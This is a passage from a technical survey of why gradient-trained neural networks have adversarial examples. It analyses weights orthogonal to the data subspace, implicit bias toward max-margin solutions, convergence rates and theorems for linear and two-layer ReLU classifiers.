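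In the limit, though, longer training does cure a linear classifier. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, the direction of w converges to that of the max-margin solution, which has no off-data weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula

w(t) = w* log t + O(log log t),

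where w* points in the max-margin direction and the remainder grows much more slowly than the first term. The off-data weights keep their length while the rest of w grows without limit, so their share of w shrinks towards zero. In the example, an output of 30 would put the off-data distance at 32, as long as the input itself. This is why Haldar and colleagues attribute the effect of frozen weights to finite training and large initial weights.

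Convergence is slow because the gradient vanishes, and larger steps can compensate. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that with a fixed step size the margin approaches its best value at a rate of only 1/log t. For linear models with an exponential loss, step sizes that increase as the gradient vanishes improve the rate to log(t)/√t.

Squared loss does not fix the problem in this way, because it has a finite minimum. Once the outputs match the labels, the gradient is zero and w stops growing. In the example, the off-data distance stays at 1.05 when the outputs reach ±1. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) likewise finds that the solution depends on the starting point for losses with a finite minimum, whereas the limiting direction for logistic loss on separable data does not.

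### Two linear layers

A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = vᵀWx. The matrix W turns the input into m hidden values, and the vector v combines them into one output. The network can represent only linear functions, with Wᵀv in place of w, but it trains differently. Its off-data sensitivity is the length of ΠWᵀv.

The gradients for the two layers are

∇_W J = (1/n) Σ gᵢ v xᵢᵀ and ∇_v J = (1/n) Σ gᵢ Wxᵢ.

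Each row of the loss gradient with respect to W is a weighted sum of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes WΠ, the off-data part of W. The gradient with respect to v is generally nonzero, so v changes, and the off-data sensitivity changes with it.

The size of this change follows from a further observation. Since WΠxᵢ = 0 for every training input, the frozen part WΠ has no influence on the outputs or on either gradient. The trained v is therefore statistically independent of WΠ, just as the initial v was. If W starts with Gaussian entries of standard deviation β, each off-data coordinate of Wᵀv is a sum of m independent random numbers weighted by the entries of v. Its standard deviation is β‖v‖, and so

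off-data sensitivity ≈ β‖v‖√ℓ, before, during and after training.

In the example with 1000 inputs, the sensitivity is 0.95 when v has length 1, the same as for a single layer. If training doubles the length of v, the sensitivity doubles to 1.9, and a move of about 1.6 cancels an output of 3.

Logistic loss makes v grow. With very small steps, ‖v‖² and the sum of the squared entries of W both change at the rate −(2/n) Σ gᵢf(xᵢ), to which every correctly classified example contributes a positive amount. The off-data sensitivity therefore increases once the network classifies the training examples correctly, although the first-layer weights responsible for it do not change.

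For a given length of v, dividing the initial W by ten divides the sensitivity by ten. Starting v near zero is a less reliable way to reduce sensitivity, because v grows to the size needed to produce the outputs. If both layers start very small, they reach nearly equal sizes, so ‖v‖ is about the square root of the length of the data part of Wᵀv. The sensitivity then grows as the square root of the output, so a tenfold rise in the output lengthens the off-data distance by a factor of only 3.2, compared with ten for a single layer.

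### Deeper linear networks

He and colleagues studied linear networks of any depth L, with weight matrices W¹ to Wᴸ. Their equations describe training with vanishingly small steps, from a start at which neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning that (Wᵏ⁺¹)ᵀWᵏ⁺¹ = Wᵏ(Wᵏ)ᵀ. Let w be the single weight vector equivalent to the whole product. On data with exactly zero variance outside P, its off-data part obeys

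d(Πw)/dt = −(L − 1) ‖w‖^(−2/L) (w·∇J) Πw.

The right-hand side is a multiple of Πw, so the off-data weights keep their direction and only change in length. With L = 1 the right-hand side is zero and they are frozen. Combining this equation with the one for the length of w gives an exact rule: ‖Πw‖ changes in proportion to ‖w‖^((L−1)/L). If training makes w ten times as long and the outputs ten times as large, the results are:

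| Layers | Off-data weights multiplied by | Off-data distance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 1.02 |

In a very deep linear network, the off-data share of w hardly shrinks as the outputs grow. Even with one layer, it shrinks slowly because the growth is only logarithmic, and depth removes most of that shrinkage.

Depth helps if the weights start too long and training has to shorten them, because the off-data weights then shrink too. He et al. call this a regularisation effect, and they call the opposite case, in which the off-data weights grow, a side effect. For squared loss, they proved that the outcome depends on where w starts relative to an ellipsoid that passes through the origin and the solution. The off-data weights grow if w starts inside the ellipsoid and shrink if w starts beyond the plane tangent to the ellipsoid at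 the solution, provided that the path does not cross the ellipsoid. Small initial weights that already point roughly towards the solution are inside the ellipsoid.

In deep linear networks, weights that start very close to the origin are slow to move away from it. He et al. showed that from a starting length of ε, the time needed in a network with L layers is at least proportional to ε^(2/L − 1). Starting 100 times closer makes this lower bound 16 times longer for five layers and 40 times longer for ten. Starting farther away does not always prevent the delay. In a simulation with ten layers, weights that started far from the origin moved close to it during training and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations.

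### Directions in which the data vary a little

The gradient along a low-variance direction is small but nonzero, so the weights there learn slowly. Suppose the loss is squared error and a direction z has standard deviation σ and is uncorrelated with the label and the other directions. The weight w_z then adds σ²w_z²/2 to the average loss, so a gradient step of size η multiplies w_z by 1 − ησ². Training diverges along the direction of largest variance, V, if η is much larger than 1/V. Reducing w_z by a factor of e (about 2.7) therefore takes on the order of V/σ² steps. If the standard deviation along z is 1% of the largest, this is about 10,000 steps.

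He and colleagues report that the largest variance in MNIST is 5 × 10¹⁶ times the smallest. No one could run that many training steps, so the weights along the flattest directions stay practically at their starting values. He and colleagues also proved that deep linear networks have the same σ⁻² time scale near the solution. Their theory suggests that small random batches could speed up convergence, but in their experiment the weights along the noisy directions still converged slowly.

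The weight that training is slowly approaching need not be small. In a finite sample, even pure noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and a large weight can exploit a tiny variation. With N examples, He and colleagues bound the final weights along the noise directions by

C/(σ√N),

where C depends on the distribution and on the target function. For σ = 0.01 and N = 10,000 this is C, which may be no smaller than the starting weights. The noise makes the final weights small only if N is well above 1/σ². If the target is nearly linear, C is small as well, because little error remains for the noise to fit. With too few examples for the noise level, He and colleagues note that stopping early can be better than training to the end, since the slow directions have not yet had time to acquire large weights.

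Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that slow learning is a cause of adversarial examples. In their setting, the "off-manifold" directions have low variance and carry information about the label. The theorems appear in the preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024). In its data model, the two classes overlap in the high-variance directions by a share ν, so a classifier needs the low-variance directions to tell the overlapping examples apart.

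The theorems cover logistic regression and a two-layer linear network whose layers are updated alternately. Along the high-variance directions, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/δ) to bring the weights within a distance δ of their best values. Along the low-variance directions, it needs (σ∥/σ⊥)² times as many, where (σ∥/σ⊥)² is the ratio of the two variances. A second theorem shows that the high-variance directions alone can reduce the loss quickly to a threshold of about ν log 2, where ν is the overlap, and that the slow rate applies below it. With an overlap of 2%, the threshold is about 0.014, so a training curve could look finished while the weights along the low-variance directions had barely moved.

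The proofs establish less than the theorems suggest, because they only bound the remaining error from above. This shows that the stated number of steps is enough, but not that fewer would fail. For squared loss, the calculation with w_z shows that fewer would fail. Haldar and colleagues also conclude that if the high-variance directions separate the classes perfectly, fast convergence is enough for robustness. That conclusion requires small starting weights, because large random weights along the low-variance directions would persist and leave the boundary close to the data.

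### Long training and second-order optimisers

Gradient descent converges slowly because it uses one step size for all directions. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This takes large steps where the loss curves little and small steps where it curves a lot, so the convergence rate doesn't depend on the variance ratio. In neural networks the Hessian is too large to invert, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates it layer by layer.

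Second-order methods speed up learning only along directions where the data has low but nonzero variance. Along an off-data direction, both the gradient and the curvature are zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, but the resulting step still lies in P.

In the 2024 preprint, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unperturbed images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They trained for 1000 epochs (passes through the training set), using either the optimiser Adam alone or Adam with KFAC. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs and test accuracy hardly changed after that, but accuracy under attack kept rising, and rose faster with KFAC. With KFAC it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST for perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. An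 earlier MNIST network with ordinary training had scored 3.5% at that strength. On CIFAR-10, 4000 epochs with Adam gave about 60% at 8/255 per pixel, compared with 47% for an earlier network trained on adversarial examples.

These figures probably overstate the robustness. All the attacks followed the gradient of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 they took only four steps of 2/255, just enough to reach the permitted limit in a straight line. After thousands of epochs the outputs are large and the gradient of the loss can be very small, so such an attack may fail even if the boundary is close. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, warn that many defences have wrongly appeared robust because gradient-based attacks failed. A stronger attack is needed to confirm a result that beats adversarial training by 13 percentage points without using any adversarial examples.

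If the improvement is real, it could come from slow learning along low-variance directions, but it could also come from larger outputs. Longer training increases the outputs relative to any remaining starting weights, which moves the decision boundary away from the data even without learning in those directions.

Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance, gained no robustness from longer training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that such networks converge to a boundary with the same margin for all examples, rather than the one with the largest margin. They also propose that adversarial training works because perturbing the training images adds variance in the low-variance directions, so the network learns faster along them.

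### Where the argument fails

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, does not leave off-data weights at their starting values. It divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size, which can turn the step out of P. Suppose that all the data lie on the line through (2, 1). Every gradient is then a multiple of (2, 1), but Adam's first step has nearly equal size in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1) or its opposite. The step's component along the off-data direction, (1, −2), is about 45% as long as the step's size in each coordinate.

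Coordinate-wise optimisers can therefore create off-data weights even when all weights start at zero, and longer training does not make these weights negligible relative to the on-data weights. In the limiting case where each step keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, the weights in this example end up proportional to (1, 1) instead of the max-margin direction (2, 1). *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* treats the general case, where the limiting direction depends on the norm the optimiser uses to measure its steps.

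The new weights may be too small to matter much. If the coordinates of a high-dimensional gradient are Gaussian, the vector of their signs has about 80% of its length along the gradient and 60% perpendicular to it. If P is a small subspace in a random position, most of that 60% is off-data, which would bring the boundary about a fifth closer. But even Adam leaves a weight at its starting value if its input is always zero, as with a permanently black pixel, because the weight's gradient is zero at every step.

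Weight decay shrinks all of w at every step, including the off-data part, so that part does not stay at its starting value. Adding noise to the training inputs gives every direction some variance, so gradient descent also changes the off-data weights, at a slow rate set by the noise variance σ².

The derivation also holds for a fully connected first layer in a nonlinear network, because the layer's gradient is still a sum of training inputs, with different multipliers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the image, so its gradient is a sum of image patches. Its filters have a frozen part only if the patches don't span all the dimensions of patch space, and 4 × 4 pixel patches have only 16 dimensions. The first layer of a convolutional network can therefore have no frozen weights even when whole images have hundreds of off-data directions.

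## Two-layer ReLU networks trained on a linear subspace

In a ReLU network with a fully connected first layer, gradient descent leaves the off-data weights of every hidden neuron at their random starting values. The length of these weights directly gives the off-data distance in a linear model, but not in a ReLU network, where a perturbation can switch neurons on or off along the way. Each switch changes how the output responds to the rest of the perturbation, so a proof has to control both the slope of the output at an input and how that slope changes nearby.

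Researchers first managed this for networks with no training at all.

### Networks with random weights

A linear function with random weights w already has adversarial examples at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from any given input x with d coordinates, because the component of w along x is only about 1/√d as long as w. For an input with 784 coordinates and norm 28, this distance is about 1.

For a nonlinear function f, the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w. The gradient must also change by much less than its own length over a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. If it does, f is nearly linear over that distance, and a step along the gradient flips its sign.

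Several papers proved that random networks meet this requirement. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) found perturbations of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) covered two-layer ReLU networks wider than the input, up to a width of about exp(d^0.24). Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any constant depth. They also proved that a random network has no adversarial examples if its depth is a large enough power of d, because it then computes an almost constant function.

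*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. The proof uses the fact that an untrained network's output at x depends on each first-layer weight vector wᵢ only through wᵢ·x. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to x is still random once that product is known, so almost the whole gradient is random too.

This argument fails after training because the weights then depend on the training inputs. wᵢ remains random only in the directions orthogonal to all of the data.

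Convolutional networks required separate proofs because their filters repeat across the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth, but gave no method for finding them. The guaranteed distance depends partly on the number of channels at each position, which is only three for a colour photograph. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the distance to about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example at that distance. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already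 reported attacks on 200 untrained convolutional networks at each input size, in which the relative perturbation needed also shrank as 1/√d.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained fully connected networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, after scaling every image to norm 28. For most test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This distance is close to the prediction for random weights, but the attack could use any direction, so the result does not show how much of the networks' vulnerability was in directions orthogonal to the data.

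### Networks whose weights stay near their start

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each neuron's weights hardly change, which theorists call lazy training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), using a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons, output weights of ±1/√m and d-dimensional inputs of norm 1. Each neuron's weight vector starts with a norm of about √d and ends within C/√m of its starting point, for some constant C.

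These small moves are enough for the network to learn, because each changes the output by at most C/m, so m of them together can change it by C, which is as large as a typical starting output. The gradient starts with a length of order √d, and lazy training can change it only by much less than that. After training, the output is therefore still of order 1 and the gradient still of order √d, so a step of order 1/√d flips the output's sign.

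Wang and colleagues conclude that, with high probability over the random initialization, every network in this regime misclassifies at least 90% of inputs under attack. The result holds for any distribution of inputs of length 1, whether or not they lie in a subspace.

The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants, where d is the number of inputs. If those constants are 1, the lower bound for a network with 784 inputs is 8.8 million hidden neurons and the upper bound is 141. No width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about 3 million. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack rose when the weights were allowed to move further, so the theorem may not describe networks trained in the usual way.

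Other work on this regime also connects the weakness to random initialization. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) analyses a network with quadratic activations, using a linear approximation around its initial weights. If the approximation leaves out the network's initial function, the resulting model is at least as robust as the true function it is learning. Including the initial function can change the robustness drastically. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis (2022) uses the same kind of approximation to compute adversarial examples without training a network. These examples also fool real networks in the lazy regime.

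### Attacks confined to a subspace

None of these theorems restricts the perturbation to P⊥. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analyzed attacks confined to a chosen subspace V. If V contains a fraction α of the gradient's length for nearly all inputs, and the gradient changes slowly, an attacker confined to V needs steps roughly 1/α times as long as an unrestricted attacker's.

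When all weights are random, P⊥ behaves like a random subspace, the case Fawzi and colleagues analysed for linear classifiers. If the data fill 32 of 784 dimensions, the gradient's projection onto P⊥ has about √(752/784), or 98%, of the gradient's full length, so restricting the attack to P⊥ barely weakens it.

Dohmatob and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks that keep random hidden weights and train only the output layer. They also compared their bounds with attacks on a fully trained convolutional network for MNIST 0s and 8s, and the attacks succeeded at least as often as the bounds predicted. But these bounds require the gradient as an input, and when training changes the hidden weights, the share of the gradient in P⊥ is no longer known in advance.

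### The trained network of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi

Melamed and colleagues proved that the off-data part of the gradient stays large in absolute terms after the hidden weights have been trained. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the ReLU function and the neurons have no bias terms. Each coordinate of each hidden weight vector wᵢ starts as a Gaussian number with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin flip, and never changes.

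Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent then trains the hidden weights with the logistic loss. The training inputs lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so there are ℓ off-data directions. The theorems place no other condition on the data, and they hold for any number of examples, any labels and any number of training steps.

Because the output weights are fixed, they cannot grow and amplify the frozen off-data weights, as they can when both layers are trained.

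### A lower bound on the off-data gradient

Call a neuron active at an input x₀ if wᵢ·x₀ is at least zero, and let k be the number of active neurons. Theorem 4.1 states that for any x₀ in P, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start,

‖Π∇N(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / 2md).

The bound depends on the fraction of neurons that are active, k/m, and the fraction of directions that are orthogonal to the data subspace, ℓ/d. The proof has five steps.

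1. Near x₀, an active neuron contributes uᵢwᵢ·x to the output and an inactive one contributes nothing. The off-data gradient is therefore the sum of uᵢΠwᵢ over the active neurons.
2. Training leaves each Πwᵢ at its starting value, so its ℓ independent coordinates are still the original Gaussian numbers.
3. These numbers have no influence on which neurons are active. Since x₀ lies in P, the product wᵢ·x₀ involves only the part of wᵢ inside P, and Πwᵢ had no effect on how that part was trained.
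4. The sum therefore adds k independent Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Every coordinate of the result has variance k/(md), so its squared length averages kℓ/(md).
5. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with ℓ independent coordinates of equal variance is less than half its average with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). Half the average is kℓ/(2md), and its square root is the bound.

Training could have invalidated step 3 of the argument. If the active neurons tended to have unusual off-data weights, the sum of those weights could be much shorter than a sum of random vectors. Montanari and Wu's proof for untrained networks relies on a similar independence, but there the weights are random in all d − 1 directions orthogonal to x₀. After training, they are random only in the ℓ directions orthogonal to the data.

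With 784 inputs, 32 data dimensions and half the neurons active, the lower bound on the length is √(0.5 × 752 / (2 × 784)), or about 0.49. It fails with probability below 10⁻²⁰. The typical length is √2 times larger, about 0.69. A linear model started at the same scale has off-data weights of length 0.98. The ReLU network's typical length is smaller by a factor of √(k/m) because inactive neurons contribute nothing.

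### Why a large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example

If the slope stayed at 0.69, moving a distance of 4.3 off the data subspace would reduce an output of 3 to zero, but the slope may change.

Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane and the network has two neurons, with weight vectors (1, 5) and (1, 0) and output weights of 1. At x₀ = (1, 0), each neuron outputs 1, so N(x₀) = 2. The vertical slope there is 5, so moving down by 0.4 would bring the output to zero if the slope stayed constant. But the neuron with weights (1, 5) switches off after a move of 0.2, and the output stays at 1 below that point. Moving up only increases the output, so no vertical move reaches the boundary, despite the steep slope at x₀.

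Random weights make such an exact failure unlikely, but a proof still has to rule out similar behaviour in a network with many neurons. Melamed and colleagues rule it out by choosing a direction other than the gradient.

### One off-data direction for every input

Theorem 5.1 uses the direction

q = (sum of Πwᵢ over neurons with negative uᵢ) − (sum of Πwᵢ over neurons with positive uᵢ).

The attacker moves along q to lower a positive output and along −q to raise a negative one. Because q does not depend on the input, it is a universal perturbation, and the attacker only has to adjust its sign and length.

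Suppose N(x₀) is positive. For a neuron with a negative output weight, a move along q changes its input in proportion to

wᵢ·q = ‖Πwᵢ‖² + (products of Πwᵢ with the other neurons' off-data weights).

The squared length is about ℓ/d. The products can have either sign, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so their total is only about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is sufficiently larger than m, the squared length dominates and the neuron's input rises. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the squared length is subtracted, so its input falls.

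Every neuron then either lowers the output or leaves it unchanged:

- An active neuron with a negative output weight becomes more active and pulls the output down.
- An inactive neuron with a negative output weight may switch on, which also pulls the output down.
- An active neuron with a positive output weight contributes less, and may switch off.
- An inactive neuron with a positive output weight stays off.

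The proof counts only the guaranteed contribution of the active neurons with negative output weights. Let k₋ be their number. (For a negative N(x₀), the active neurons with positive output weights take their place.) If k₋ is zero, the theorem gives no bound. Otherwise there is a perturbation z along q with

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k₋) · √(d/ℓ)

that changes the sign of the output. It brings the output to −N(x₀) or below, so the network is at least as confident in the opposite label. Tanay and Griffin's mirror images give a linear classifier exactly this reversal.

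The proof would not work with the gradient in place of q, because the gradient contains only the active neurons' weights. The inner product of an inactive neuron's weights with the gradient therefore lacks the squared length of its own weights and contains only products with other neurons' weights, which can have either sign. Some inactive neurons with positive output weights could then switch on and raise the output again. Including every neuron in q prevents this but makes the direction less efficient. The cosine of the angle between q and the direction of steepest off-data descent is about √(k/m), so the two are about 45° apart when half the neurons are active.

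Bubeck and colleagues had already pointed out that random ReLU networks have a universal perturbation, the sum of all hidden weight vectors multiplied by their output weights. The vector q is the part of that sum orthogonal to the data subspace, up to sign and length. Training doesn't change this part, so the same q works before, during and after training.

Theorem 5.1 holds under the condition

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d),

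with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)). The condition makes sure that the squared length dominates for every neuron at once. The random events in the proof concern only the starting off-data weights, so a favourable start makes the bound valid for all inputs in P together.

### The theorems at the size of MNIST

Melamed and colleagues' experiments include MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, which gives d = 784 and ℓ = 752. The condition requires at least 567 off-data directions for 3 hidden neurons, which these data satisfy, but 906 for 4 neurons, which is more than the number of pixels. At this size, the existence theorem therefore covers networks with at most 3 hidden neurons, and the guaranteed probability is only 1 − 5/√784, or about 82%.

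With 3 neurons, either one or two can be active and opposing. The bound on the perturbation's norm is about 35 times the output with one opposing neuron and about 17 times with two. A typical input scaled to have coordinates of size 1 has norm 28, so the perturbation is guaranteed to be shorter than the input only if the output is below about 0.8 with one opposing neuron, or about 1.6 with two.

In a wider network, a natural guess is that half the neurons are active and half of those oppose the current label. A quarter of all neurons would then count toward the bound, making it 46 times the output. The table compares this bound with the estimate from the slopes at x₀, again for 784 inputs and 752 off-data directions.

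| Off-data move | Length per unit of output | Length for an output of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient, if the slope stays constant | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Along q, if the slope stays constant | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Upper bound from Theorem 5.1 | 46 | 139 |

The bound is about 23 times the estimate for the same direction. A factor of 2 comes from counting only the opposing neurons, and another 2 from pushing the output to −N(x₀) instead of zero. The rest allows for the possibility that a neuron's off-data weights are short, that products with other neurons cancel half of the effect, and that q is longer than average. The real distance is probably much closer to the estimates, although the estimates are not proven.

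The theorem becomes informative at larger sizes. If 96% of directions remain orthogonal to the data, a network with 100 hidden neurons meets the condition once it has about 67,000 inputs, the size of a 259 × 259 greyscale image. For an output of 3, the guaranteed perturbation is then about half the norm of the input. Reducing it to a tenth of the norm requires about 1.9 million inputs, and the condition then allows about 1,900 hidden neurons.

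Melamed and colleagues state in a corollary that if the shares of off-data directions and of opposing active neurons stay constant as d grows, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times the output, while the input's norm grows as √d. The smallest outputs on the training points should stay below roughly log²d, so at those points the perturbation's length relative to the input's norm tends to zero. But at d = 784, log²d is about 44, which is larger than the input's norm, and it does not fall below √d until d is about 5,500. Points with larger outputs need proportionally longer perturbations.

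### Wider and deeper networks

Networks used in practice often violate the width condition, because their hidden layers are as wide as the input or wider. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, with good reason. The proof requires every neuron to move in the right direction, whereas the output depends only on the sum over all neurons. In a wide network, many neurons may move the wrong way, but their errors should largely cancel. Each neuron's input also changes less, so fewer neurons switch on or off. Earlier proofs by Bubeck and colleagues and by Montanari and Wu cover wide networks because they track the sum, but they assume that all the weights are random.

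The gradient bound has no width condition, and its reasoning extends to trained output weights and to more layers. In a deeper network with a fully connected first layer, let v be the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs of the first-layer neurons. As with two linear layers, v does not depend on the off-data weights, so the off-data gradient has a length of about

‖v‖ √(ℓ/d).

In Melamed and colleagues' network, ‖v‖ is √(k/m), which gives the typical value behind Theorem 4.1. In a deeper network, training can make v longer or shorter, and the formula alone does not determine which. The formula also does not determine how the slope changes away from x₀, so a long v guarantees a large gradient at x₀ but not an adversarial example.

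Daniely's 2025 overview of related work lists only two results on the existence of adversarial examples in trained networks, both for two-layer networks. The evidence for off-data perturbations in wider and deeper trained networks is experimental. Melamed and colleagues attacked three-layer networks on the projected MNIST images, and perturbations confined to P⊥ changed the predicted labels.

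## What remains when training converges

Gradient descent does not change the components of a ReLU network's weights that are orthogonal to the data, while under logistic loss the other components grow without limit. Haldar and colleagues therefore object that the vulnerability Melamed and colleagues proved comes from large initial weights and unfinished training, and would disappear at convergence.

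### The off-data weights in the limit

The objection uses a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every parameter by α > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The two-layer ReLU network

N(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

has this property, with the power α² when training changes both layers.

Let n be the number of training examples and θ the list of all parameters. Suppose gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, at some point brings the average logistic loss below 1/n. Then the length of θ goes to infinity and its direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions of the max-margin problem

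minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A point can satisfy them without being the best solution, but they are enough to determine the form of each neuron's weights:

wⱼ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ vⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Here λᵢ ≥ 0, with λᵢ > 0 only for examples whose output is exactly yᵢ, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at xᵢ and 0 if inactive. Each weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in the data subspace P, then Πxᵢ = 0 for every i, so Πwⱼ = 0.

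Relative to the length of θ, the off-data weights therefore shrink to zero, as they do in a linear classifier trained with logistic loss.

Melamed and colleagues' network has fixed output weights. An off-data move of length r can change its output by at most a constant times r, and training never changes that constant, so the off-data distance grows at least in proportion to the output. When training changes both layers, the output weights grow too, and the distance is only guaranteed to grow as fast as the square root of the output, as with two linear layers.

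The argument depends on the L2 norm in the max-margin problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the KKT conditions for a general norm. In these conditions, the weighted sum of training gradients equals a subgradient of ½‖θ‖², which is θ only for the L2 norm. With optimisers biased towards another norm, off-data weights can remain in the limit, as in the earlier example where sign-based steps turned the weights away from the data.

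### How close training gets to the limit

The reply to Haldar and colleagues is that nobody trains for long enough to move the boundary that far from the data. In the earlier example with 784 inputs and 752 off-data directions, an output of 3 puts the boundary about 4.3 from the input. Moving it to 28, the norm of a typical input, requires an output of 19. Because outputs grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps, this takes roughly ten million times as many steps.

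Experiments need special measures to approach the limit. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations until the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which requires outputs of about 69. Haldar and colleagues' own classifiers for photographs stopped at a loss of about 0.02, which corresponds to an output of about 4.

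Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved how slow the last stretch is for a very small ReLU network. It has two hidden neurons and two training points, the numbers −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent does converge to it, but from almost every starting point with low enough loss the remaining error shrinks only as 1/ln t. The boundary sits at

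(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights and the denominator grows like ln t. With standard random weights and zero biases, the boundary starts at 0, moves away in the first iterations, and then creeps back.

In about 10% of successful runs, the constant has an absolute value of at least 1. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best boundary requires a denominator of 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps. Getting within 0.1 requires a denominator of only 10, which an ordinary training run can reach. So convergence is too slow for training to reach the exact limit, but training can sometimes get reasonably close. The example also has no off-data direction, so it supports the reply only by analogy.

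### Why a max-margin network can still be fragile

Convergence would remove the off-data weights, but it would not necessarily make the network robust. Maximising the margin of a linear classifier maximises the distance to the boundary, whereas the max-margin problem for a ReLU network keeps the parameters small.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d training inputs that point along the d coordinate axes, each of length √d, half of them positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per example, give every example the correct output of ±1:

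- In the robust network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1. Each input activates only its own neuron, and the others stay off until the input has moved by √d/2.
- In the fragile network, neuron j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Each input lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons, so a small move can switch on many of them at once.

The fragile network has smaller parameters, so it is better by the max-margin criterion. An attacker can fool it at a positive example by adding 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples. Each of the d/2 negative neurons then contributes −4/d, which changes the output from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8, in any dimension. With 784 inputs, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 14.

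The general theorem covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. It assumes m training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to each other, with

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. If the smaller class makes up a share c of the examples, one perturbation of length at most of order √(d/(c²m)) flips every training example, up to its sign. Vardi and colleagues also construct a network that fits the same data and withstands perturbations of order √d.

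The perturbation is a multiple of z = Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the KKT formula shows why it works. In the inner product wⱼ·z, the product of each training input with itself contributes a term of size d, while the products of different inputs contribute little because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The result has the same sign as vⱼ, so subtracting z lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises it for every neuron with a negative one. Melamed and colleagues' universal off-data perturbation works the same way, with random starting weights in place of the training inputs. But z is a sum of training inputs, so it lies entirely in the data subspace.

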